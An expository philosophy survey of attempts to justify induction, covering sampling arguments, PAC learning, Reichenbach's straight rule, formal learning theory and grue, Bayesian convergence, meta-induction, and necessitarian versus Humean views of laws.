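The same paper doubts that anyone could show that chance had determined which sample was observed. In its example, a philosophy professor observes 250,000 of the more than a million birds on the planet Yog. At least 99 per cent of the possible samples of that size match the population, meaning that their share of black birds is within 0.01 of the true share. To conclude that her own sample has a 0.99 probability of matching, she has to treat each matching sample as no less likely to be hers than each misleading one. Her only ground for this seems to be the principle of indifference, applied because she has no more reason to expect one sample than another.

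Now she imagines a demon who makes sure that she sees a misleading sample. She has no evidence for or against the demon, so if she applies the principle of indifference again, she should give it a probability of 1/2. But any probability above 0.01 makes the probability that her sample matches fall below 0.99. So she needs a reason to apply the principle to samples and not to demons.

Campbell and Franklin would call the demon a bare possibility, and they say that such possibilities cancel out. No doubt she should ignore it. But saying that misleading and helpful demons cancel out requires assigning them probabilities, and counting sets of birds does not give those probabilities.

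Charles Sanders Peirce, who also justified induction by sampling, granted that induction is valid only if "the supernal powers withhold their hands and let me alone", according to Error Statistics' *The Supernal Powers Withhold Their Hands And Let Me Alone* (2014). The blog post compares this with weighing. If we test a scale on objects of known weight and correct the errors, we can trust it with other objects, unless we think that our ignorance of an object's weight affects the scale. We could likewise test a sampling method on populations whose composition we know. Such tests give us a much better reason for trust than the number of possible samples does, but we learn their results from experience, so they cannot provide the a priori answer that Williams wanted.

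### Once the colours are known

Henderson thinks the argument's more serious problem is its last step, which goes from the claim that samples usually match their populations to a claim about this population given what this sample looks like. Ian Hacking distinguished two things "high probability" can mean here. People who always conclude that the population is close to their random sample will be "usually right", but it does not follow that the conclusion is "credible on each occasion". Patrick Maher (1996) criticised the step in a similar way, although he agreed with Williams's defenders that direct inference doesn't require a sample known to be random.

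In the emerald example, the person who gives every sequence of colours the same prior probability can accept all of Williams's arithmetic. Before looking, they can be about 97 per cent confident that the share of greens among the first 100 emeralds will be within 0.1 of the share among all 1,000. If all 100 turn out green, they still expect only about half of the other 900 to be green, so they are now almost certain that the sample does not match the whole. They have made no mathematical mistake, because they can agree that nearly all samples match while believing that this one is a rare exception.

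Someone who started out thinking every possible number of green emeralds equally probable would instead be more than 99.99 per cent sure, after seeing 100 green ones, that the sample matches the population. The two people use the same arithmetic of samples and differ only in their priors.

A defender of Williams can answer that the observed colours are no reason to distrust a sample unless we already have opinions about the population. Reichenbach's rule is to use the narrowest class for which we know the proportion of samples that match. We don't know that proportion for all-green samples, because in any particular population either all of them match or none do, and we don't know which. The narrowest class with a known proportion is therefore the class of all samples of 100. But someone who is about as confident of a match whatever colours turn up is reasoning very much as if they had started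 with the even spread over numbers of greens. That may be why, as Henderson reports, many people suspect that the argument relies on something like the principle of indifference.

In *Hume, Induction, and Probability*, Millican (1996) concluded that a priori reasoning about probability was the only strategy with much prospect of defeating Hume. He examined several attempts, including those of de Finetti, Williams and Stove, and judged that all fail.

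The reading that Hacking calls "usually right" may still be enough for a reliabilist. Reliabilists hold that knowledge comes from methods that generally lead to the truth, so they do not need a probability for each conclusion. On that view, a person who samples at random and concludes that the population is close to the sample may gain knowledge, provided the sampling really is random.

### Never quite "always"

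So far the conclusions have been approximate, but a law allows no exceptions. Suppose that each trial has the same chance *q* of failing, independently of the others. The probability of 100 successes in 100 trials is then (1 − *q*)<sup>100</sup>. This equals 0.05 when

*q* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/100</sup> ≈ 0.0295.

Statisticians call this figure, about 3 per cent, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance of failure. If the chance were higher, a perfect run of 100 would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. That is not the same as being 95 per cent sure that the chance is lower. After *n* successes in a row, the bound is roughly 3/*n*. It takes 2,995 successes to lower it to 1 in 1,000, and about 3 million to lower it to 1 in a million.

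No number of successes alone can rule out a small chance of failure. A 1 in a billion chance would be practically undetectable in any realistic experiment, yet it makes an exception certain in an endless series of trials. The coin from the bag avoids this problem only because the person knows that the bag contains no coin with, say, a 0.999 chance of heads.

It is easier to draw conclusions about a finite population. If 28 of 1,000 emeralds were blue, a random sample of 100 would still have a probability of just over 5 per cent of being all green, and with more blue emeralds the probability would fall below 5 per cent. If only one emerald were blue, 950 would have to be examined to reduce the probability of missing it to 5 per cent.

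### Learning a rule from a limited class

The calculation for a perfect run also underlies a theory of learning that computer scientists and philosophers have used to explain when finite samples are enough. Leslie Valiant described this theory, now called *probably approximately correct* learning, in 1984. A learner receives correctly labelled examples that some process produces independently, and has to find a rule for labelling further examples from the same process. The learner aims to be probably (say, with probability 0.95) approximately right (say, wrong about at most 5 per cent of new examples).

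Suppose that the true rule belongs to a finite class of *H* rules, and that the learner picks any rule in the class that fits all *n* examples. A rule that is wrong more than a fraction *e* of the time fits them all with a probability of at most (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>, just as with the perfect run. The probability that *any* such bad rule in the class fits them is therefore at most *H*(1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To keep this below a risk *d*, it is enough that

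*n* ≥ ln(*H*/*d*)/*e*.

Suppose someone is learning to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones by 20 yes-or-no features. If they know that either a single feature determines whether a mushroom is edible, or the mushrooms are all edible or all poisonous, there are only 42 possible rules, and 135 mushrooms are enough. If each of the 2<sup>20</sup> combinations of features could be either edible or poisonous, the formula requires about 14.5 million mushrooms, more than the number of combinations.

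The formula does not depend on how common each kind of mushroom is, so the guarantee holds for any distribution. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis extended such results to infinite classes in 1971. Their results depend on the largest number of examples that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. This number is one for the class of rules "edible if the cap is wider than *w*", for all widths *w*, although the class contains infinitely many rules. The rules can label a single mushroom either way, but none of them labels the narrower of two mushrooms edible and the wider one poisonous. If the number is finite, some finite sample size is enough for every distribution. No finite size is enough for every distribution if the number is unlimited, as when the class contains every possible rule for infinitely many kinds of mushroom. This last result is related to the no-free-lunch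 theorem.

The philosopher Gilbert Harman and the engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni argued in *Reliable Reasoning* (2007) that this theory bears directly on the problem of induction, which they understood as a question about how reliable inductive methods are. The theory answers part of that question precisely, without requiring a prior over the rules. But the learner has to restrict the class of rules beforehand, and if the true rule is not in that class, more examples will at best lead to the least bad rule in it.

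The theorem also assumes that the new cases come from the same process as the sample, so it gives no reason to doubt a believer in grue, who expects the unobserved emeralds to differ from the observed ones. Bacon's Beth could use the formula to reach a sound conclusion about the emeralds that the aliens left in New Mexico, but it would not justify any conclusion about emeralds in California.

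## Methods that succeed in the long run if any method does

Reichenbach accepted that nobody can prove that new cases will be like those in a sample, but he defended induction on the ground that it will succeed if any method does. Henderson quotes his 1938 comparison with a doctor who does not know whether an operation will save a patient but knows that nothing else could.

If a method will succeed in the long run provided any method does, people have a reason to use it, but this doesn't give them a reason to think its present conclusion is true.

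### Reichenbach's vindication

Reichenbach took the aim of induction to be finding the limits of frequencies. The frequency of green among emeralds has the limit *p* if, for any margin above zero, there is a point in the series after which the frequency stays within that margin of *p*. His rule, now known as the *straight rule*, is to posit that the frequency observed so far will hold approximately for the rest of the series. To posit something, in his sense, is to bet on it. Briesen, in *In Defence of Science*, sets out the argument for the rule roughly as follows:

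1. Either the frequency has a limit or it does not.
2. If it does, the straight rule will find it in the long run.
3. If it does not, no other method of prediction will succeed either.
4. So the straight rule is never worse than other methods and may be better.

Step 2 follows from the definition of a limit and assumes nothing about nature. But it is also true of infinitely many other rules. Carnap's rules, for example, also converge on the observed frequency, whatever the value of *k*. After 100 green emeralds, the straight rule posits a frequency of 1, while Carnap's rule for two colours with *k* = 1,000,000 gives 0.500025. The two will agree as closely as anyone likes if the series goes on long enough. For any finite sample and any number between 0 and 1, there is also a rule that posits that number today and follows the straight rule from tomorrow. So the argument does not favour any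 prediction about the next emerald over any other. Salmon and BonJour both complained that we make all our predictions in the short run, and that Reichenbach's argument does not rule out any short-run prediction.

Reichenbach replied that the straight rule is the simplest of these rules and carries the smallest risk. Briesen adds that the others work only because they gradually turn into it. This is a fair reason to prefer the straight rule in general, but it does not make 1 a better estimate than 0.500025 after 100 emeralds.

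Salmon, in *On Vindicating Induction* (1963), tried to eliminate the other rules with two further requirements. The first is that the estimated frequencies of all the possible colours must add up to 1. This excludes a rule that adds a tenth to every observed frequency at the start, since the estimates for green and blue would then add up to 1.2. The second is that an estimate must not depend on the language we use. With *k* = 1, Carnap's rule gives 11/12 for green after ten green emeralds if the possible colours are green and blue, but 11/13 if we divide blue into light and dark. But the straight rule also depends on language unless we limit the predicates we may use. After 100 green emeralds, it gives one prediction if we use "green" and the opposite one if we use "grue". Salmon therefore had to restrict the predicates, and Goodman had already asked what justifies such a restriction.

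### Changing one's mind at most once

In the 1960s, Mark Gold and Hilary Putnam, a student of Reichenbach's, took a different approach that grew into *formal learning theory*. It keeps the aim of reaching the truth in the long run but adds others, such as not changing one's mind more often than necessary. These extra aims limit what a person may conjecture now.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002, revised June 2026) defines a hypothesis as *refutable* if, whenever it is false, a finite number of observations will eventually rule it out. A hypothesis is *verifiable* if, whenever it is true, a finite number of observations will eventually rule out all its rivals. In an endless series that will include every emerald, "all emeralds are green" is refutable but not verifiable, while the reverse is true of "some emerald is not green."

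Someone who conjectures that all emeralds are green, and gives this up on seeing one that isn't, will end up with the right answer whatever happens, after at most one change of mind. A sceptic who never goes beyond the evidence will never give the right answer if all emeralds are green. Someone who insists that there is a blue one somewhere must eventually abandon this, or they will be wrong for ever if all are green. After they abandon it, a blue emerald may turn up and force a second change of mind.

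The person who reaches the truth this way may never know that they have. As William James put it, "no bell tolls".

The same reasoning applies to grue. For each number *t*, let *grue(t)* be the hypothesis that the emeralds before the *t*-th are green and the rest are blue. Suppose either one of these hypotheses is true or all emeralds are green. The table gives the number of times each of three people changes their mind. The first conjectures green until a blue emerald appears. The second starts with grue(3) and switches to green if that fails. The third always conjectures that blue will start with the next emerald.

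| How the series goes | Green until refuted | Grue(3), then green | Always blue from the next one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green for ever | 0 | 1 | never settles |
| Blue from the 3rd emerald on | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Blue from the 10th emerald on | 1 | 2 | 9 |

A single blue emerald refutes every hypothesis but one, which no number of green emeralds can do. So it is safe to start with the hypothesis that all emeralds are green and move to a grue hypothesis if a blue one appears, but not the other way round.

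In *Means-Ends Epistemology*, Schulte (2001) reports a proof that only one rule satisfies three conditions. It always reaches the truth, its maximum number of changes of conjecture is as low as possible for a rule that always reaches the truth, and no other such rule is at least as fast in every case and faster in some. That rule is to conjecture that all emeralds are green until a blue one appears. Without the speed condition, a person may also suspend judgement for a while, but still may not conjecture that all emeralds are grue.

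All of this depends only on which observations rule out which hypotheses. Translation does not affect that, so it does not matter whether "green" is a simpler word than "grue". Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would describe the favoured hypothesis as "grue up to a certain emerald and bleen after it", but would have the same reason to conjecture it.

### Which rivals to take seriously

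The result does depend on the list of rival hypotheses. David Chart constructed a list on which the same reasoning favours grue, using emeralds that are green, then blue for a while, then green for ever. A simple version has three kinds of rival for someone who has seen 100 green emeralds:

- All emeralds are green.
- Every emerald from the 101st on is blue.
- The emeralds are blue from the 101st up to some later point, and green ever after. (There is one such hypothesis for each later point.)

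This person should expect the 101st emerald to be blue, because starting with blue requires at most one change of conjecture, while starting with green may require two. If they start with green and the 101st is blue, they must eventually conjecture that the rest are blue, and a later green one may then force a second change. If they start with blue and the 101st is green, only the first hypothesis is left, so they change once. They also change once if the 101st is blue and a green one turns up later.

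Schulte, in *What To Believe and What To Take Seriously*, accepts Chart's example and replies that the theory was meant only to choose among a given list of hypotheses, and that which hypotheses deserve to be on the list is a separate question. Separating the two questions is reasonable, but a believer in grue can then dispute which hypotheses belong on the list. Someone investigating emeralds must therefore already be right about which possibilities are serious.

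The advantage of conjecturing that all emeralds are green also depends on the series being endless. Suppose there are exactly 1,000 emeralds, and they are either all green or turn blue at some point. Someone who conjectures that only the last one is blue will change their mind at most once, either when blue turns up early or when the last emerald turns out to be green. By this measure they do as well as someone who conjectures that all are green.

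Keeping a hypothesis until it is refuted does not always lead to the truth. Suppose that either all but finitely many emeralds are green or all but finitely many are blue. No finite set of observations can refute either hypothesis, so someone who waits for a refutation will keep their first guess forever, even if it is false. A method that works is to switch whenever more than 70 per cent of the emeralds observed so far have the other colour. It eventually settles on the truth, but there is no limit on how many times it may switch first.

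Claims about chances are not refutable in this strict sense, so Konstantin Genin and Kevin Kelly ask instead that a method's chance of giving the right answer approach 1 as the sample grows. Genin also found that, with common statistical tests, a larger sample can lower the chance of a right answer. One such test declares a coin unfair if a fair coin would give a result at least this lopsided less than 5 per cent of the time. If the coin's chance of heads is 0.9, the test has a 53 per cent chance of detecting the unfairness after six flips, 43 per cent after eight and 77 per cent after nine.

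Daniel Steel argued in 2010 that formal learning theory solves Hume's problem, and Colin Howson disputed this. Howson seems to be right if the problem is whether a particular conclusion is justified. Someone who has seen 100 green emeralds has a good reason to conjecture that all emeralds are green, because no other conjecture is as efficient. But efficiency gives them no reason to expect the 101st to be green. Someone can follow the best strategy for finding the truth and still have been wrong at every stage so far.

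Genin and Kelly connect the theory with knowledge by focusing on changes from a true hypothesis to a false one. On some theories of knowledge, a true belief is knowledge only if no further evidence would lead the person to replace it with a false one. If all emeralds are green, someone who conjectures this until it is refuted will never give it up. However, someone who first tries many grue hypotheses and then settles on green for good also never abandons a truth.

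### Certain of success by one's own lights

Bayesians have a long-run guarantee of a different kind. In *Pride and Probability*, Zaffora Blando explains a theorem that Paul Lévy published in 1937. It applies to any hypothesis about an endless series, such as that all the emeralds are green or that half of them are. A person who conditions on the colours one at a time must be certain, before starting, that their credence in the hypothesis will approach 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

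The certainty of success is the person's own, since they give a probability of 1 to the set of series on which they succeed and 0 to the rest. For example, someone who gives every sequence of colours the same probability will always give a probability of 0 to the hypothesis that all emeralds are green, even if it is true. The theorem still applies to them, because they were certain from the outset that the series would not be all green.

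Brian Skyrms regards this as enough. It would be odd for a person to ask why the actual series should not be one on which they fail, because the probability in question is their own degree of belief. The theorem therefore rules out one sort of scepticism, in which a person with consistent credences doubts that they will learn from experience, but it gives outsiders no reason to share that person's confidence.

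In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) objects that this makes arrogance compulsory ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). His argument uses a notion of size from topology, which can be explained with a game. Two players take turns extending a series of colours, each adding as many emeralds as they like. A set of series is *meagre* if the second player can keep the finished series out of it whatever the first player does. Mathematicians think of meagre sets as small, and Belot calls a property typical if only a meagre set of series lacks it.

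No finite sample settles the hypothesis that blue emeralds eventually stop turning up. Belot calls a person open-minded about such a hypothesis if, whatever they have seen so far, some further observations would bring their credence to at least 1/2 and others would bring it below 1/2. On every turn, the second player can choose observations that do first one and then the other. The person's credence then keeps crossing 1/2 forever and never converges. So this person fails on a typical series but must be certain of succeeding.

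This problem does not arise for the simplest laws. If a person gives positive probability to all emeralds being green, and to every finite sequence of colours, they will reach the truth about that law on every series of observations. Their credence in it falls to 0 if they see a blue emerald and approaches 1 as they see an endless run of green ones. Even if their prior for the law is 0, they fail only on the series in which every emerald is green. Zaffora Blando identifies wider classes of question on which success is typical, including those that finitely many observations can always answer to any desired precision. But every sufficiently complex class contains questions on which failure is typical.

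Belot's notion of size is also a poor guide to what to expect. On every turn, the second player can add heads until they make up 90 per cent of the series, then tails until heads make up only 10 per cent. The frequency of heads then has no limit. So the series with a limiting frequency form a meagre set, although a fair coin has a chance of 1 of producing a series in which the frequency of heads tends to one half. Nobody concludes from this that we should expect a fair coin to produce a series without a limiting frequency. Belot's defenders can say that topological size is objective, whereas a prior is one person's opinion, but the coin's chances are objective too.

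Huttegger (2015), in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, thinks that Belot's worry largely disappears once we understand convergence in terms of large but finite numbers of observations. That seems sensible, because nobody will ever make infinitely many observations.

### Doubt and countable additivity

Lévy's theorem requires *countable additivity*, the rule that if the possibilities in an endless list exclude one another, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their separate probabilities. Elga (2016), in *Bayesian Humility*, argues that Belot's objection has no force against Bayesians who reject this rule, because they can allow people to doubt that their opinions will converge to the truth. Nielsen and Stewart (2019), in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, also explore dropping the rule.

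A woman might give probability 1/2 to all emeralds being green and 1/2 to there being a first blue one somewhere, but probability 0 to each particular position for the first blue emerald. Countable additivity forbids this, since an endless list of zeros adds up to 0, not 1/2. If she accepts it anyway, the green emeralds she sees rule out only positions that had no probability, so her credence in the law is still 1/2 after a million of them. Under countable additivity, the probability that the first blue emerald comes after the *n*-th must shrink towards 0 as *n* grows, so a long enough run of green emeralds raises any positive prior for the law as close to 1 as one likes.

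Pomatto and Sandroni (2018), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Inductive Inference*, distinguish doubting that observation can establish whether there is any law from doubting that it can identify the true law if there is one. They give axioms for credences that correspond to each doubt and relate both to countable additivity. The woman has the first doubt if she thinks that the colours after the first blue emerald would be random. She has the second if she thinks that all the later emeralds would be blue. She is then certain that the series follows some rule, but as long as the emeralds are green she gets no closer to knowing which. If her credences were countably additive, she could have neither doubt, because Lévy's theorem covers both questions.

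Credences of this kind can also lead people astray, even though her attitude may look like modesty. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) replies to Elga and to Nielsen and Stewart, showing that their proposals allow a person's credences to converge to certainty in a falsehood. Something like this could happen to someone who thinks it equally probable that the position of the first blue emerald came from flipping a fair coin until it landed heads, or from a process that gave every position a probability of 0. If the first blue emerald is the 5,000th, that result had a tiny probability under the coin process and probability 0 under the other, so the person becomes certain that it was the coin. They would have drawn the same conclusion from any other position, and they could have known this beforehand.

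A sceptic about laws can therefore have credences that are consistent in a weak sense. Whether reason requires countable additivity is disputed, so a Bayesian cannot use Lévy's theorem to show that everyone must expect to learn.

### Following the best predictors

The third step of Reichenbach's argument is false, because methods can succeed when there is no limiting frequency. In a series of one green emerald, then two blue, four green, eight blue, and so on, the frequency of green keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3, but anyone who notices the pattern can predict every later colour. Briesen gives the example of a soothsayer who foresees which people will die after eating a poisonous mushroom, although the frequency of deaths never settles.

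Reichenbach replied that a successful soothsayer's record of correct predictions would have a limiting frequency, which we could find with the straight rule. That is true, but it supports using induction to judge soothsayers, not to make predictions about mushrooms. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has turned the reply into a method, *meta-induction*, which predicts events by combining the predictions of other methods according to each method's past success.

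Schurz's meta-inductivist predicts a weighted average of all the forecasts made by a group. A forecaster's weight is the amount by which their success rate exceeds the meta-inductivist's own, and those who have done worse get no weight. In the long run, the meta-inductivist's success rate is at least as good as that of any forecaster in the group, whatever the world is like. Imitating whoever was right last time doesn't guarantee this. If two forecasters always disagree and take turns being right, the imitator is always wrong, while each of them is right half the time.

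A related scheme gives a numerical guarantee. In each of *T* rounds, *k* forecasters and the meta-inductivist each predict a number between 0 and 1, and their loss is the prediction's distance from the true value. Each forecaster starts with a weight of 1, which we multiply after every round by e<sup>−*η* × loss</sup>, where *η* is a positive number chosen beforehand. Let *L* be the meta-inductivist's total loss and *L*\* the best forecaster's.

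- At the end, the total weight is at least the best forecaster's own weight, e<sup>−*ηL*\*</sup>.
- The total starts at *k*. A lemma of Hoeffding's implies that each round multiplies it by at most e<sup>−*η* × (the meta-inductivist's loss) + *η*²/8</sup>. So at the end it is at most *k*e<sup>−*ηL* + *Tη*²/8</sup>.
- Putting these together and taking logarithms gives *L* − *L*\* ≤ (ln *k*)/*η* + *ηT*/8.
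- The right-hand side is smallest when *η* = √(8 ln *k*/*T*), and it is then √(*T* ln *k*/2).

Dividing by *T*, the average loss exceeds the best forecaster's by at most √(ln *k*/2*T*). With 10 forecasters and 1,000 rounds, this is √(2.303/2,000), or about 0.034. The number of forecasters matters surprisingly little:

| Forecasters | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds | 100,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.107 | 0.034 | 0.003 |
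| 1,000 | 0.186 | 0.059 | 0.006 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.263 | 0.083 | 0.008 |

These figures hold for every possible sequence of events, so they do not depend on a prior or on the uniformity of nature. They also resolve the objection that Reichenbach's guarantee applies only in the long run.

### Optimal and reliable

The guarantee covers only forecasters whose predictions the meta-inductivist can see, so a soothsayer who keeps quiet may do far better. Eckhart Arnold objected that the number of forecasters must also be finite. Tom Sterkenburg objected that Schurz has not shown meta-induction to be optimal when new methods keep joining the group. Schurz has answered both. The restriction to finitely many forecasters seems fairly harmless, since no one can consult infinitely many.

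A method can also be nearly as good as the best forecaster and still be bad. If the best of the ten forecasters has an average loss of 0.5, the theorem guarantees an average loss of at most 0.534 over 1,000 rounds, but always answering 0.5 guarantees a loss of at most 0.5. Reliabilists who want methods that generally lead to the truth therefore need more than Schurz's theorem. They also need someone in the group to predict well.

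Schurz adds a second step to defend ordinary induction, which predicts events from past events rather than from forecasters' records. Scientific methods have been much more successful than clairvoyance, so a meta-inductivist will give them most of the weight. Since the case for meta-induction is mathematical, this use of past success is not circular. Briesen proposes a simpler first step, applying the straight rule to the records of different methods. In the long run this will identify any reliable method, and we then find that science has the best record. His version is easier to explain to someone who trusts clairvoyants, but it brings back the old difficulty that other rules for judging records also converge and any finite record is compatible with a different limit.

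Grue is a problem for both. Suppose one forecaster always predicts green, and another predicts green for the first 100 emeralds and blue after that. After 100 green emeralds, their records are identical. A meta-inductivist who listens only to these two must give them equal weight, and so expects green and blue equally for the 101st. After that emerald, the wrong forecaster quickly loses influence, so the average loss remains small and the guarantee holds. But the guarantee doesn't help someone who wants to know the colour of the 101st. They could give the first forecaster more weight from the start, but that would amount to choosing a prior.

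Briesen also points out that meta-induction justifies only predictions about the next case, whereas scientists want general laws. A meta-inductivist can keep predicting that the next emerald will be green without ever having a reason to say that all emeralds are green.

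## Laws as the explanation of regularity

David Armstrong, John Foster and other philosophers tried to justify belief in laws, not only predictions about the next case. They thought that observing 100 green emeralds supports a law that emeralds are green, because the law would explain why all 100 are green, whereas coincidence would not.

### From the sample to the law

Armstrong set out this answer in 1983. On his view, a law that all emeralds are green is something more than the fact that they are. It is a relation of necessity between two properties, being an emerald and being green, which guarantees that whatever has the first also has the second. Philosophers who believe in connections of this kind are called *necessitarians*. As Beebee (2011), in *Necessary Connections and the Problem of Induction*, explains, Armstrong divides an induction into two steps:

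1. All the emeralds observed so far have been green. The best explanation is a law that emeralds are green, so there is such a law.
2. If there is such a law, the unobserved emeralds are green too.

The first step is an *inference to the best explanation*, and the second is a deduction. In an inference to the best explanation, we accept the hypothesis that would best explain what we have observed. A woman who finds droppings and a gnawed packet in her kitchen reasons this way when she concludes that she has mice.

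Foster argued, using gravity as his example, that bodies have always gravitated, that the best explanation is that they must, and that they therefore always will. Laurence BonJour defended a more general version. He held that we can know without observation that a long and steady frequency very probably has some explanation other than chance, and that the best explanation is usually an objective regularity that the sample reflects.

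Armstrong argued that someone who thinks a law is just a regularity can't take the first step. On that view, "All emeralds are green" means that the observed emeralds are green and the unobserved ones are green. The first half can't explain why the observed emeralds are green, because nothing explains itself, and the second half can't either, because it is about other emeralds.

*The Naïve Regularity Theory of Laws* (2006), a set of lecture notes, points out that two facts can together explain what neither explains alone. For example, a block fits into a hole because the hole is a triangle with one-inch sides and the block is a triangle with 0.9-inch sides. The notes also object that many good inductions do not involve laws. If 99 of the 100 coins in someone's pocket turn out to be copper, we can reasonably expect the last one to be copper too, without any particular explanation in mind.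 A defender of Armstrong can reply that we still assume there is some explanation, perhaps that the owner collects copper coins.

### Laws as the best summary

Necessitarians contrast their view with the *Humean* view, named after Hume because he doubted necessary connections. In David Lewis's version, the best known, the world is a vast mosaic of particular facts, none of which makes any other happen. For Lewis, the laws are the axioms of the true description of this mosaic that best balances simplicity and information. A complete list of the facts would be informative but too complicated, while "something happens" would be simple but tell us almost nothing.

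*Governing Without A Fundamental Direction of Time* (2021) contrasts the Humean view with the view that laws govern the world. For a Humean, what particles do determines what the laws are, not the other way round. Whether it is a law that all emeralds are green therefore depends partly on emeralds that nobody has dug up yet. Critics conclude that such a law cannot explain why the observed emeralds are green, since their being green is part of what makes it a law. And if nothing connects the observed emeralds with the rest, it is hard to see why they should be a guide to the rest.

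Lewis had an epistemological motive for his account of laws. According to *Humean Disillusion* (2023), he thought that rival accounts made laws unknowable by cutting them off from the particular facts that are our evidence for them. Chen (2022) replies in *The Simplicity of Physical Laws* that Humean laws summarise everything that ever happens, and we observe only a small part of it. So a Humean also has to infer something far larger from limited evidence.

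### Bhogal's internal problem

Humeans have tended to answer that Hume's problem of induction is a problem for everyone. Ned Hall calls the worry about induction "silly". In *Induction and the Glue of the World*, Bhogal thinks that this answer treats two tasks as one. The first is to convince a sceptic, which perhaps nobody can do, and the second is to hold a coherent view, acceptable to oneself, on which people can learn by induction. Bhogal argues that Humeans have special trouble with the second.

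Bhogal's argument uses an example from Galen Strawson. A device sets the colour of every pixel on a screen at random, ten times a second. By chance, the screen seems to show a film in which a woman enters a house and puts a kettle on. If we know how the screen works, we should not expect to see the kettle boil. Bhogal adds a second screen, which plays a real film for five minutes and then changes to random colours. After two minutes we should expect the film to continue for three more minutes and then stop. He concludes that an explanation supports predictions only as far as it extends.

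Humeans can explain a good deal by fitting small patterns into larger ones. If all ravens are black, this pattern explains why the 20 ravens we have seen are black, and why the next five will be. But the most general patterns do not fit into anything larger. Bhogal therefore argues as follows:

1. If we think that a wider pattern would have no explanation even if it held, we should not expect an observed pattern to extend that far, unless we have special information, such as the word of an oracle.
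2. Humeans think that the most general patterns in the world have no explanation, whatever they are.
3. Humeans have no such special information.
4. So Humeans should not expect observed patterns to extend to the most general ones.

According to this argument, a Humean can predict the color of the next few ravens but can't conclude from experiments that energy is always conserved, which would be a serious loss to physics. At the end, Bhogal admits to being a Humean and hopes to show that the first premise does not apply to the most general patterns.

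That hope seems reasonable. With the screen, we know not only that the film has no explanation but also that each pixel gets its colour independently of the others, so it is foolish to expect the kettle to boil. A Humean can say that nothing explains the order in the world without saying that its parts are like random pixels. Bhogal grants that the mosaic does not come from a chance process, so the example supports his first premise less well than it seems to. The argument would be stronger if Humeans had some reason to treat all possible mosaics as equally probable.

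### Why a law for all time?

Beebee's objection to the necessitarians is that they have overlooked another explanation of the sample. Compare two hypotheses:

- *Timeless:* being an emerald and being green are necessarily connected at all times.
- *So far:* being an emerald and being green have been necessarily connected until now.

A timeless law and a law that has held so far would both explain why every emerald we have observed was green, but the second implies nothing about the next emerald. Inferring the timeless law from the one that has held so far requires induction, which Armstrong's first step was supposed to justify.

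One reply is that a genuine necessity could not lapse. Beebee answers that Armstrong himself thinks the connections between properties are contingent, so being an emerald and being green might never have been connected. She imagines a God who glues two properties together for a few billion years and then removes the glue. Armstrong held that this could not happen, because a property is the same thing wherever and whenever it occurs. Psillos (2017), in *Induction and Natural Necessities*, objects that two things can stay the same while the relation between them changes.

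Another reply is that the timeless law is simpler, since a connection that ends would need an end date. Beebee points out that "so far" doesn't mention a date. If Liverpool have failed to score because their striker is injured, his injury explains the failure even if we don't know when he will be back. Foster thought that a law limited to one period would be more puzzling than a timeless one, because we would want to know what was special about the moment it ended. Beebee replies that this would puzzle only people who already expect things to go on as before.

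Beebee's timeless hypothesis entails her "so far" hypothesis, however, so the second must be at least as probable as the first whatever we observe. The real rival to a timeless law is a connection that has lasted until now and will lapse later. Because that connection has to end at some point, the appeal to simplicity has more force against it than she allows. But it gives the sample the same probability as the timeless law does, so the sample can't favour either.

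Suppose, for example, that a person assigns a probability of 1/2 to a timeless law about 1,000 emeralds and spreads the other half evenly over the 1,000 places at which the connection might lapse and the emeralds turn blue. After 100 green emeralds, they have ruled out 100 of these places, and the probability of the timeless law has risen only to 0.53. The probability that the next emerald is green is 0.9995. So this person has excellent reason to expect another green emerald but little more reason than before to believe in the law.

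Eduardo Castro defended Armstrong by arguing that a timeless connection unifies all the time-limited ones, one for every moment. Psillos replies that we need only one kind of connection, which has a "best before" date or can break under some condition, much as iron stops being magnetic above a certain temperature. He adds that inference to the best explanation also goes beyond the evidence, so it needs defending as much as induction does. He thinks the metaphysical answer may work only if externalism is right, in which case we can learn from a sample if the connections do last, whether or not we can show that they do.

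Brian Ellis tried to exclude lapses by making laws part of what things are. On his view, repelling other electrons is part of being an electron, so nothing could be an electron and fail to do it. Beebee accepts this for the sake of argument and asks how we know that the particles we meet tomorrow will be electrons. They might be "schmelectrons", a kind we have never encountered that behaves differently. We can likewise ask whether the white crystals in the salt cellar are still salt. Jadeite and nephrite, for example, are different minerals that look so alike that people long called both "jade".

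Beebee considers a more modest claim, that people who already believe in timeless connections have a reason to trust induction. She replies that Humeans who already believe in timeless regularities have just as good a reason. Bhogal agrees with her about the sceptic, but thinks Armstrong can still coherently say the unchanging law is the best explanation.

### Chances that depend on the future

The dispute extends to objective chances. As *Laws of Physics* (2023) explains, chances are not part of the Humean mosaic, but the best summary of it can include probabilities. Such a summary is better if it *fits*, meaning that it gives the world's actual history a high probability. On this view, a coin's chance of landing heads depends partly on the results of future flips, so someone who concludes from 60 heads in 100 flips that the chance is 0.6 has already taken a view about those results. For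 a necessitarian, the chance exists before the flips and can help explain their results.

The Humean view also faces a problem that Lewis called the "big bad bug". Suppose that people will flip coins of a certain kind only 1,000 times in all of history and, to simplify, that the chance of heads is just the overall frequency. If the chance is 1/2, there are exactly 500 heads. But a chance of 1/2 gives that total a probability of only about 2.5 per cent, and by the Principal Principle our credence should match that probability. So if we know that the chance is 1/2, we should be certain that there are 500 heads and also only about 2.5 per cent confident of it.

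Lewis's account is less strict than this because a good summary may round off. Even so, a chance of 1/2 gives some probability to 1,000 heads in a row, which would make the chance something other than 1/2. Lewis eventually amended the principle to allow for what the chances imply about history. In the simplified case, knowing that the chance is 1/2 is then like knowing that a box holds 500 heads and 500 tails. If the first 100 flips all land heads, the probability that the next one does is 400/900, or about 0.44. This is consistent, but few people think of a fair coin this way.

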